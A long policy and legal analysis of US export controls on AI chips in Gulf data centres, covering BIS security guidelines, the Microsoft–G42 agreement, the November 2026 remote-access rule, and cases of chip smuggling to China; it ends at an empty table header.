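BIS did not allow windows in the core server areas. It also required operators to have either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Parts of the building had to meet a US Defense Department standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

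These measures make it harder to steal or tamper with servers. A full GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne, so a thief would more likely take individual trays, which hold four GPUs each. An auditor can set off an alarm without warning and time the guards' response. The guidelines also cite a control that calls for testers to try to get past the building's entrances.

Operators also needed procedures to prevent the "seizure" of chips. BIS did not specify who might seize them, but in the Gulf the possibilities include a host government and an invading army. Guards could do little to stop either, so a sensible plan would include a way to erase data and lock the servers remotely.

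The guidelines required a threat analysis but didn't mention missiles or drones, which an analysis for the Gulf would now have to cover. An attack also makes theft easier to hide, because an operator could report stolen servers as destroyed. To check such a report, an auditor should ask for serial numbers recovered from the wreckage.

### Cybersecurity

An intruder with an administrator's password can use the chips, or copy the models on them, without entering the building. BIS therefore required security consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. It also required measures to detect tampering with hardware and software, and logs showing who used the systems.

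An auditor could try to log in with a former employee's account, or pick 50 administrator actions from the logs and ask who approved each one. A certificate for Microsoft's American data centres would not be enough, because the staff and local network in Abu Dhabi are different.

The original version of the VEU programme required similar evidence. Applicants had to submit a cybersecurity plan, a plan for reporting incidents and, if they were cloud providers, their standard settings for customer accounts, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

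### Staff vetting and access

Under the guidelines, operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data centre. They were to exclude anyone who had worked for a party on the Entity List, or for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau. People who had worked for other companies headquartered in those places needed extra checks.

The test was based on employment history. A Chinese citizen who had worked only for Microsoft could pass, while a Briton who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, could not. The test could also exclude many people in the Gulf with no connection to China, because D:5 includes Lebanon and Iraq. For example, a Lebanese engineer who began her career in a ministry in Beirut would fail.

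Vetting reduces the risk that an insider will steal equipment, copy a model or let an outsider in, but it is difficult in a workforce as international as the UAE's. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff there, from 40 countries, and a data centre also needs cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers from other firms. To check the vetting, an auditor could match every entry in a month of badge records to a vetting file or an escort, then call some of the workers' former employers.

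### Supply chain

BIS required operators to stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and on equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks. That list includes Huawei, ZTE and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, so a data centre with American servers could still fail the requirement because of its security cameras.

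The main danger is that a supplier has left itself a way into the network. An auditor can scan the network and compare every device with the purchase records. Because some manufacturers sell equipment under other brands, the auditor should also open a few devices.

The restrictions also covered owners and business partners. Operators had to disclose joint ventures with companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and could have no ties to those countries' armed forces, including joint research. They also had to report investors from those places, except for holdings below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower. Semafor put Microsoft's value at $3.85 trillion in November 2025, so the guidelines, read literally, would have made it report any Chinese company that owned 0.00003 per cent of its shares. BIS would probably have had to accept less than full disclosure from any large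 listed company.

To keep chips from going missing in transit, operators also needed a shipment plan with approved carriers, anti-tampering measures and an unbroken record of who had custody. They had to report any theft or loss within 30 days.

### Inventory, reporting and audits

In reports due to BIS each February and August, operators had to count the controlled chips at each site and any that had been lost, damaged, moved or resold. They also had to keep records for five years. The count is meant to expose diversion, but the operator prepares it, so its reliability depends on how well it is checked.

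BIS required an outside assessor, accredited under FedRAMP, to certify the main security controls each year. It also wanted operators to agree in advance to let US officials inspect records and buildings, because those officials have no general right to enter a data centre in another country.

The outside assessor would probably visit more often than US officials but would be less independent, because the operator would normally choose and pay for the assessment. There are few government inspectors, and BIS's officer in the UAE also has other sensitive goods to monitor.

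### Customer identity checks

Cloud companies borrowed the term "know your customer" (KYC) from banking for checks on who a customer is and who owns it. These checks are meant to stop restricted companies from renting chips through a front. BIS's January rule on chip exports to China and Macau requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The rule doesn't cover the Gulf, but its wording suggests what a Gulf licence might contain.

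Microsoft now has a legal reason to check customers in all four countries, whether or not its chips needed a licence. BIS's November rule requires data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners as part of complying with the limit on computing power for Chinese-headquartered companies. An auditor could test these checks by applying for a large GPU cluster through a new company with a hidden owner and seeing whether anyone asks who owns it.

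The VEU guidelines also made operators responsible for keeping their chips from being used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Ownership checks would not always reveal such misuse, because a ministry planning it could pass any identity check. A cloud operator also usually can't see what its customers are computing.

### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

Microsoft and G42 created the IGAA in April 2024, alongside Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. The US government was worried about G42's past ties to China, and the agreement gave Microsoft a way to answer those concerns. Microsoft's minority stake and Smith's board seat give it information about G42 and influence over the company, but not control.

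According to Microsoft, the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better in areas including building and network security, data protection, responsible use of AI and know-your-customer checks. It also covers compliance with export controls and the transfer of technology to others.

Microsoft says it consulted both governments, as well as members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress, and changed the agreement in response. It says it has also built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards. The Abu Dhabi Media Office mentions consultation with the two governments too, but its shorter account appeared in an announcement of Microsoft's investment, so it is weak independent confirmation.

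The IGAA is a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42, despite the word "intergovernmental" in its name. Microsoft doesn't say in its account who would enforce it. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so one company would have to act against the other.

| | Licence condition | IGAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The licence holder and others the conditions cover | Microsoft and G42 |
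| Who can enforce it | The US government | Presumably each company against the other |
| Cost of a breach | Fines, loss of the licence and, for wilful violations, possibly prison | Presumably damages or the end of the partnership |
| Who can change it | BIS | Presumably the two companies |
| Chips that arrive without a licence | Does not apply | May apply |

Microsoft has a conflict of interest in enforcing the conditions, because it profits when G42 grows. A public dispute over security would reduce the value of its stake in G42 and damage its relations with the UAE government. But Microsoft has much more to lose if BIS stops trusting it because of a scandal at G42.

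The US government could give the agreement legal force by making compliance with it a condition of a licence. It is not public whether BIS has done so. BIS also has simpler leverage, because G42's place on the UAE list is temporary.

The IGAA has mattered more since July 2026 because chips that G42 receives without a licence have no licence conditions. This private contract may therefore contain the most detailed security duties that apply to those chips. Microsoft's description suggests that the duties cover all of G42, but without the text it is impossible to tell whether they extend to servers in which Microsoft has no part.

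### Protecting model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission and retrain it to remove safeguards. A GPU must load a model's weights to run it, so copies of the weights for the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft offers on its UAE GPUs are presumably in the country.

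The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first US export control on AI model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new class, ECCN 4E091, for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS also extended the control to some weights produced abroad, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

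Microsoft's UAE chips were enough to reach that threshold. A GB300 GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed, a typical rate for training. The 5,000 to 7,500 GPUs in Microsoft's September 2025 licences could therefore carry out 10²⁶ operations in about five to eight months.

The VEU guidelines would have barred a validated operator from training such a model in the Gulf without BIS's permission. The operator could still have run one for customers, or fine-tuned one using up to a quarter as many operations as the original training. It could also have stored the weights there if a company headquartered in the United States or a close ally owned or ran the data centre. Microsoft's own data centres would have qualified if they met the security standards, but one that G42 both owned and ran would not have.

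To limit how fast model weights could leak, BIS also told operators to keep them on dedicated devices and cap the output rate of every connection to them. If a connection could carry all the weights out within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface that accepts requests and returns answers. For a one-terabyte file, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary 100-megabit internet line could move that file in less than a day.

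According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abolished 4E091, the export control classification for advanced AI model weights, in November 2026. The practical change may be small because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but companies no longer have to plan for needing a licence to export model weights.

Giving a model's weights to a company on the Entity List would probably still require a licence. Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has long treated sending software abroad as an export. BIS has not treated it as an export when foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it. By the same reasoning, Microsoft exports a model when it copies the weights to Abu Dhabi, but not when a customer in Dubai asks the model a question and receives only an answer.

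Otherwise, the protection for model weights is mostly commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons to demand security in their contracts with Microsoft, and Microsoft's licences or the IGAA may cover weights too. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also keep weights encrypted while running a model. Microsoft has not disclosed which of these protections it uses in the UAE.

### A checklist for a new hall in Abu Dhabi

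Suppose Microsoft opens a hall with 20 racks of GB300s in January 2027. The hall has 1,440 GPUs in 360 trays and needs about 3 megawatts. Microsoft owns and runs the servers, which arrived without a licence, and rents the building from a local company that is not an approved party.

In the table, "law" marks duties that apply to this hall under the EAR, and "guidelines" marks conditions that BIS wrote for validated end users. Microsoft could adopt those conditions voluntarily, or the IGAA might require it to meet them.

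| Item | Basis | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient and end users | Law | BIS's list, and company records linking the local Microsoft company to its parent | The landlord is the consignee |
| Transport | Guidelines | Seal numbers and custody records | Nobody can account for a night in a warehouse |
| Building | Guidelines | Timed alarm tests and patrol logs | Guards take 25 minutes to respond |
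| Other equipment | Guidelines | Purchase records matched to a network scan | The scan finds a router that nobody bought |
| Administrator access | Guidelines | Access logs and a penetration test | A former engineer's password still works |
| Staff | Guidelines | Vetting files matched to badge records | A cooling contractor enters alone with no file |
| Inventory | Guidelines | A count of trays matched to the serial numbers their GPUs report | A tray has been "under repair" for months |
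| Customers | Law | Ownership records, starting with the largest customers | The final owner of a large customer is unknown |
| Model weights | Probably contracts with developers | Transfer logs and encryption settings | A large outbound transfer has no explanation |
| Outside assessment | Guidelines | The annual report and proof of repairs | The same fault appears two years running |
| Records | Law | Shipping documents kept for five years | Staff can't match a rack to its shipment |

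The auditor should count every tray instead of taking a sample. If four of the 360 trays are missing, a random check of 36 has only about a one in three chance of finding a gap. Even a check of 180 would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The auditor should also compare the physical count with the serial numbers that the GPUs report over the network, because an empty tray can look normal from the front of a rack.

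The legal consequences of a failure depend on which safeguard fails. If the landlord takes delivery as the consignee, the shipment needed a licence and the exporter may have broken the law, even if no chip leaves the building. A slow response by guards in the same hall would not break any published export rule. In Riyadh, where the servers would need a licence, the same slow response could be a violation if BIS had made the 15-minute limit a condition of that licence.

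## Renting the chips to customers: the November 2026 remote-access rule

Microsoft rents out the computing power of its Gulf GPUs. Since 19 November 2026, whether it needs a licence for the chips can depend on who rents that power. BIS's remote-access rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. Under that section, a company needs a licence to ship covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.

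The licence is for the chips, so the supplier or the data centre's owner or operator has to apply to BIS, not a company in Shanghai that wants to rent GPUs in Abu Dhabi. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if their use changes. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a data centre above the limit may still get a licence.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This could matter to companies with questions about the wording, because BIS officials have to interpret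 a text they did not write.

### The limit in numbers of chips

An operator adds up the TPP of the GPUs it provides to the restricted group. The table shows how many of each model it can provide without exceeding 12 million.

| GPU | TPP each | Most GPUs within the limit | Combined 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | About 750 petaflops |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | About 750 petaflops |
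| GPU in a GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 500 petaflops |

Two hundred GB300 GPUs need about 424 kilowatts, a small fraction of a modern data hall's power. If Microsoft used total processing performance (TPP) to convert its UAE licences into A100-equivalents, the 200-GPU limit is about 3 per cent of the computing power those licences cover.

A customer that trains models in 16-bit formats can get 50% more speed under the limit by renting older chips, because TPP includes the GB300's very fast 4-bit mode even if the customer doesn't use it. A Chinese company that wanted the most training power below the limit would therefore rent H100s rather than GB300s.

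Even so, the limit is low enough to stop a company from training a leading model at one site. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, the chips in the table would take 10 to 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for BIS's abolished control on model weights. They could still fine-tune smaller models or answer a great many users' questions.

The limit applies to each data centre, so a Chinese company could rent 200 GPUs from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them exceeding it. The rule will probably slow Chinese companies' training more than their everyday use of AI, because it is difficult to split one training run across ten distant sites but easy to divide users' questions among them.

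### Which chips and customers count

The control covers chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, which is listed separately in 3A090.c. Building US-origin chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the control. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on that exemption here.

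The test for customers depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It covers the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese bank, but not the Shanghai branch of a German bank or an independent company founded in Dubai by a Chinese citizen. Liu (2026) reported in June, in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries already faced similar restrictions when they bought chips. The November rule applies the same approach to renting.

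D:5 covers more than 20 countries, though public debate about the rule is mostly about China. The list includes Iraq, Lebanon, Libya and Sudan, whose companies are natural customers for a cloud region in the Gulf. GPUs that Microsoft rents to an Iraqi bank count towards the same limit as those it rents to a Chinese carmaker.

BIS's wording is less clear on whether an operator should add up the computing power it provides to different customers. One passage refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in D:5 or Macau, while others refer to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, a site could serve ten Chinese companies with 200 GB300 GPUs each without a licence. The phrase "aggregate TPP" might mean only the total across chips. But BIS says it wants to restrict data centres that supply large volumes of computing power to such companies, and Morrison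 Foerster also uses the plural when describing the limit. Counting all these customers together is therefore safer.

The control also covers indirect access. If a Dubai reseller rented 250 GB300 GPUs from Microsoft and sold time on them to a company in Beijing, Microsoft would have to check more than the reseller's address.

Shared GPUs are harder to count. Suppose Microsoft runs a model on 1,000 GPUs for thousands of customers, and one small Chinese company sends it a few questions a day. Counting all 1,000 GPUs would put the site far over the limit because of that one customer. Counting only the share the company uses would fit BIS's emphasis on "significant" volumes much better, but BIS does not specify which method to use in its summary of the control. Microsoft would benefit from a clear answer because it sells access to many AI models this way.

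### Knowledge and due diligence

Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If Microsoft ships GPUs to Abu Dhabi in March, having already signed a contract that will take its Chinese customers over the limit in June, it needs a licence in March. If the customers instead ask unexpectedly for more computing power in June, the March shipment was lawful, but Microsoft may need a licence before it agrees to the request.

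A chip supplier normally knows much less than the data centre operator about who uses the chips. Nvidia may not know who rents the GPUs in a Microsoft data centre, so it might ask for a written statement about those customers before shipping. Microsoft has the customer accounts and usage records, so it would find it hard to claim it didn't know who they were.

BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, even if the customer would not count towards the limit. For example, a Saudi company with a 20 per cent Chinese shareholder would not normally count, because its ultimate parent is not Chinese. The operator should still examine the stake and find out whether the shareholder controls the company in some other way.

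BIS's January rule on chip exports to China and Macau requires applicants to list remote end users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to the Federal Register. A Gulf operator could use this as a model for a register covering all of Country Group D:5, recording each customer's ultimate parent, the GPUs it rents and whether it resells access to them.

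A register alone would not be enough, because cloud customers can often add GPUs in minutes without speaking to anyone. The operator also needs a quota that stops the group as a whole from exceeding the limit.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software online shops use to suggest products or social media companies use to choose videos. It said these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption benefits Chinese shopping and video apps with large foreign audiences, which need a lot of computing power for recommendations.

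It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A GPU that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night without the cloud operator noticing. The operator could ask the customer to promise in its contract to use the GPUs only for recommendations, and then watch for signs of other uses. A training run tends to keep many GPUs busy at a steady rate for weeks, while demand for recommendations rises and falls with the app's audience. But a social media company also has to train its recommender, so heavy, steady use would give the operator reason to question the customer but wouldn't prove a violation.

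### Linked data centres

The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", so operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's GPUs between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so the buildings may be far apart.

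An Azure region with several availability zones seems to fit this description, because customers can spread work across the zones and keep copies of their data in each. Microsoft would be wise to treat the three sites of Saudi Arabia East as one data centre.

Whether two separate regions are linked is a harder question with much larger consequences. It seems too broad to treat them as linked just because Microsoft's network connects them and customers can copy data between them. Azure customers generally choose a region for their work, and Microsoft doesn't run its regions in the UAE and Qatar as a single unit. But BIS has not confirmed this narrower reading. If a network connection and the ability to copy data were enough, all of Azure might be one linked data centre, and 200 GB300 GPUs could be the limit for every D:5 customer that Microsoft serves outside the United States. Morrison Foerster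 names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for companies to raise in their comments.

Wartime attacks on data centres give Gulf operators a strong reason to link sites, so that one can take over when another fails. But under § 744.24, each new link can also combine the sites' restricted customers.

### A worked case with several Chinese-owned tenants

Suppose an American company runs a cloud site near Abu Dhabi with four Chinese-owned tenants.

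| Tenant | GPUs | TPP | Counts towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai office of a Chinese online retailer, running a customer-service chatbot | 60 GB300 | 3,600,000 | Yes |
| Research centre of a Chinese carmaker | 50 GB300 | 3,000,000 | Yes |
| Emirati logistics company that a Shenzhen group bought last year | 200 H100 | 3,166,400 | Yes |
| Chinese-owned video app, choosing clips for its users | 100 GB300 | 6,000,000 | No, if the recommender exception applies |

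The first three tenants use 9,766,400 TPP, so the site is within the limit and has room for another 37 GB300 GPUs. The retailer counts because its chatbot is not a recommender, even though BIS lists online retailers as an example of companies that use recommenders. If the operator had missed the logistics company's change of owner, it would have calculated a total of 6.6 million TPP.

The site's total depends on how the video app's owner uses its GPUs. If the owner started training a chatbot on half of them, the total would rise by 3 million to 12,766,400, which is over the limit.

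Now suppose the video app sticks to recommendations, and the operator links the site to another in Dubai so that they can share work and back each other up. The Dubai site has one relevant tenant, a Singapore games studio with a parent in Beijing, whose 45 rented GB300 GPUs provide 2.7 million TPP, far below the limit for a single site. But the linked sites together provide 12,466,400 TPP, so the operator now needs a licence even though no customer has rented more GPUs.

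BIS's control covers chips going into a data centre that exceeds the limit, so the operator's next shipment to either site needs a licence even if all the new GPUs are for a Dutch customer. Taking back eight GB300 GPUs from the Chinese tenants would bring the total under 12 million. The operator could also keep the restricted customers' GPUs out of the shared system, which Morrison Foerster suggests multi-site operators consider.

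### The 90-day period and the comment period

Data centres that exceeded the limit before 19 November have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline and carry on "face future export restrictions". BIS's summary applies the recommender exception to the whole licence requirement, so a site whose D:5 customers run only recommenders presumably doesn't have to apply for a licence.

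The 90-day grace period is for data centres that were already providing the service. A data centre that first crosses the limit in January gets no grace period. BIS gave shipments already on their way only a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as a period for companies with pending chip sales, but exporters cannot rely on that description.

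The operator has to obtain the licence by 17 February, not just apply for it. An ordinary application can easily take the full ninety days, so an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could reach the deadline without a decision. An operator that hadn't applied by early December would be sensible to start cutting its customers' GPUs while it prepared the application.

BIS put the rule into effect without inviting comments first, as it did in July. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule binds them in the meantime. The deadline for existing services falls 29 days after comments close, so an operator can't count on BIS changing the limit before then.

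### The dispute over earlier rentals

A company that rented large numbers of GPUs to Chinese customers before November may also have to consider whether that was legal. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says companies already needed a licence to ship chips "for" entities headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

BIS could read the word "for" broadly. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 GPUs in 2025 because a Chinese company had agreed to rent them all for five years. Although the Malaysian company received and ran the chips, BIS could argue that they were for the Chinese company from the start and that the shipment had needed a licence.

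Morrison Foerster regards BIS's assertions about earlier deployments as contestable, and operators have good evidence for contesting them, including BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York who introduced a bill to cover remote access, likewise told colleagues that existing physical controls did not apply to it. The House passed the bill, according to Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026), an Associated Press report.

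The operators' argument is strong for ordinary cloud services, where chips arrive before anyone knows who will rent them. It is weaker, and BIS's position is most plausible, when a data hall is built for a single Chinese tenant, because the old opinions concerned the supply of computing power and contained little about the purpose of a chip shipment.

The dispute makes the 90-day period riskier, so operators already providing the service need legal advice before they apply for a licence. An applicant would normally have to describe its existing service, which might give BIS evidence of what BIS considers a past violation. An operator that doesn't apply has to cut the service or risk losing access to new chips.

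### What the rule asks of Microsoft in the Gulf

Microsoft's approval in the UAE almost certainly doesn't exempt it from § 744.24, because that section belongs to Part 744, whose controls still apply to approved parties. According to BIS's summary, the section applies to data centres "wherever located", and the only exception mentioned is for recommenders. The exclusion for companies headquartered in the US belongs to a different part of the rule and doesn't help Microsoft.

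If Microsoft exceeded the limit at a UAE site, it would lose the main benefit of being an approved party there. It would have to apply for a licence for its next GPUs, and BIS could reduce the quantity or attach conditions. The same applies to G42 and Core42 at their own data centres while their approval lasts.

Microsoft already needs a licence for AI chips in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, and § 744.24 gives BIS a second reason to require one. If Microsoft expects to exceed the limit, it should tell BIS in its application. A licence for a cluster serving Saudi ministries would be a poor basis for renting 300 GPUs to a Chinese construction company that works for those ministries.

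The amount of computing power Microsoft rents to D:5 companies in each of its Gulf regions is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is near the limit. The business at stake is small. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.31 per GPU per hour, 200 GB300 GPUs cost about $4 million a year to own and run, while Microsoft plans to spend more than $5.5 billion on UAE infrastructure by the end of 2029. Microsoft would do best to set a cap somewhat below 12 million TPP for each region and turn away D:5 customers whose rentals would exceed it.

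A Chinese company might accept that cap from Microsoft and rent the rest from a local operator. Microsoft isn't responsible for an unconnected rival's customers. But if Microsoft linked its region to a partner's data centre, for example to provide backup for a government client, it would need to know how many D:5 customers the partner had.

### The five other countries

The same rule introduced a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within those countries. Shippers must file reports to use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies; according to Stan, these reports are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

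This part of the rule doesn't change the licence requirements for the Gulf, but it could change who wants to rent chips there. Chinese companies have used data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, and local operators now need licences to expand. Some of those operators' customers may look to the Gulf for computing power, so Microsoft and its partners should expect more enquiries from new companies with unclear owners.

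The UAE also risks penalties if its data centres become known as a way round the rule. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or downgrade their status under the EAR. The UAE had joined the most favoured Country Group only four months earlier.

### Responses to the rule

China has objected most loudly. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. On 17 November the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). As reported, neither warning specified what China would do. Two days later, ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that companies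 that stand to lose access to chips were concerned.

Microsoft, the other large American cloud companies and the four Gulf governments do not appear to have taken a public position on the rule. Their silence is weak evidence of approval, because the rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman, a bad time for any company to ask for easier terms. Cloud companies may also dislike the due diligence but welcome limits on smaller rivals that depend on Chinese customers. The positions of Nvidia and the other chipmakers are unclear.

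The comments due by 19 January may show more, but companies can ask BIS to keep confidential business information out of the public file. BIS can amend the rule at any time, so an operator should check the current text of § 744.24 before each shipment and before linking two sites.

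## Detecting diversion and weighing the case for Gulf exports

Barred customers can get controlled chips, or the use of them, through resale, shell-company purchases or rented access. In a resale, a lawful buyer receives the chips and then sells them on. A shell company exists to hide the real buyer, so the deception begins before the order. Its paperwork names an end user in a permitted country, and the servers then go on to China. With rented access, a barred company uses the chips over the internet without moving them.

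Microsoft's ownership of a site makes resale much less likely. Business Recorder's valuation of Humain's 35,000 chips implies about $29,000 each, so a tray of four is worth around $115,000. That could tempt a technician or a small dealer, but by reselling chips Microsoft would risk its whole export business for a trivial sum. The remaining physical risks are theft by staff or contractors and careless disposal of old GPUs.

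Buying servers through a shell company is also harder, because Microsoft orders them in its own name and needs them for its own customers. Having a local partner take delivery would weaken that protection.

Microsoft's ownership of the data centres helps least against misuse through rented access. A front company can open an Azure account and use the chips remotely, so an inventory would still find every GPU in place. Microsoft does have the account and usage records, which an investigator might never get from a small operator. But the 12 million TPP limit on computing power for D:5 customers protects against front companies only if Microsoft knows who owns its customers.

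### Prosecutions and estimates

American prosecutors have repeatedly described the shell-company route. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 with similar fronts and false paperwork, involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs. Federal agents also arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

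At $30,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, $300 million would buy 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft's September 2025 licences for the UAE covered between 5,000 and 7,500 GPUs, though these are probably faster than most of the smuggled ones.

The case most relevant to data centres involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, to a case they had brought in March. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, identifies Shao as a Chinese electronics executive.

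The alleged method suggests that relying on inspections is risky. Prosecutors say the conspirators set up replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report. The March case involved employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer. The Justice Department also says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

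An indictment contains allegations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Texas guilty pleas are better evidence that smuggling happened, but they cover only one scheme. Prosecutions can't show the total amount of smuggling, because they include only the smugglers investigators caught.

There are only rough estimates of the total number of chips smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, four times the number the US government later approved for Humain. The range is too wide to show much more than that smuggling is a large business.

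There is much less evidence about the Gulf. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source as saying that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to several countries, including the UAE. No public prosecution appears to involve chips from a Gulf data centre, and according to Morrison Foerster, BIS singled out five countries for diversion risk in November, none of them in the Gulf. This doesn't show that the Gulf is safe, because there have been fewer chips to divert and little time to discover any diversion. Chip exports to the four Gulf countries in Microsoft's plan have required a licence since 2023, and the largest approvals date only from late 2025.

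### The Nvidia affair and Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote-access rule as the government's first policy response to the scandal.

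On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never publicly acknowledged this before, and Nvidia had long denied it.

He also gave a rough history of Nvidia's concerns about Megaspeed. He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

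Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to server manufacturers. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. When Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said their users were "not my customers" and called knowing the end users "a real problem". The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

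Huang's admission is strong evidence because it contradicts his company's earlier position and hurts its case for looser controls. His account of what Nvidia knew is weaker evidence because he has an obvious interest in it. He did not estimate how many chips smugglers had taken, and his testimony does not implicate Microsoft or any site in the Gulf.

On 3 December, the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement covers only the evidence the department had that day, so it doesn't rule out later findings against Nvidia. The new indictment five days later doesn't conflict with it, because that indictment concerns other people.

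### Inspections and inventories

BIS can visit a foreign data centre to check that the chips are there and that the licence holder is using them as promised, but it has few people to do this. The Center for a New American Security found in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. The agency's budget that year was about $191 million, less than the value of the servers in the California case. Congress has since increased the budget.

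BIS seems to be putting more of its effort into enforcement and less into helping companies comply. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the Commerce Department now engages less with industry. A small Gulf operator is more likely to make an honest mistake than Microsoft, which can pay lawyers to interpret an unclear rule.

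David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in 2025 that smuggling from large data centres would be easy to detect because an inspector could go in and count the racks. The alleged replica servers show that counting is not enough, because an inspector has to confirm that the GPUs inside are real and running. Inspectors also need to arrive without much notice, so that the operator can't borrow servers to fill the gaps.

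| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
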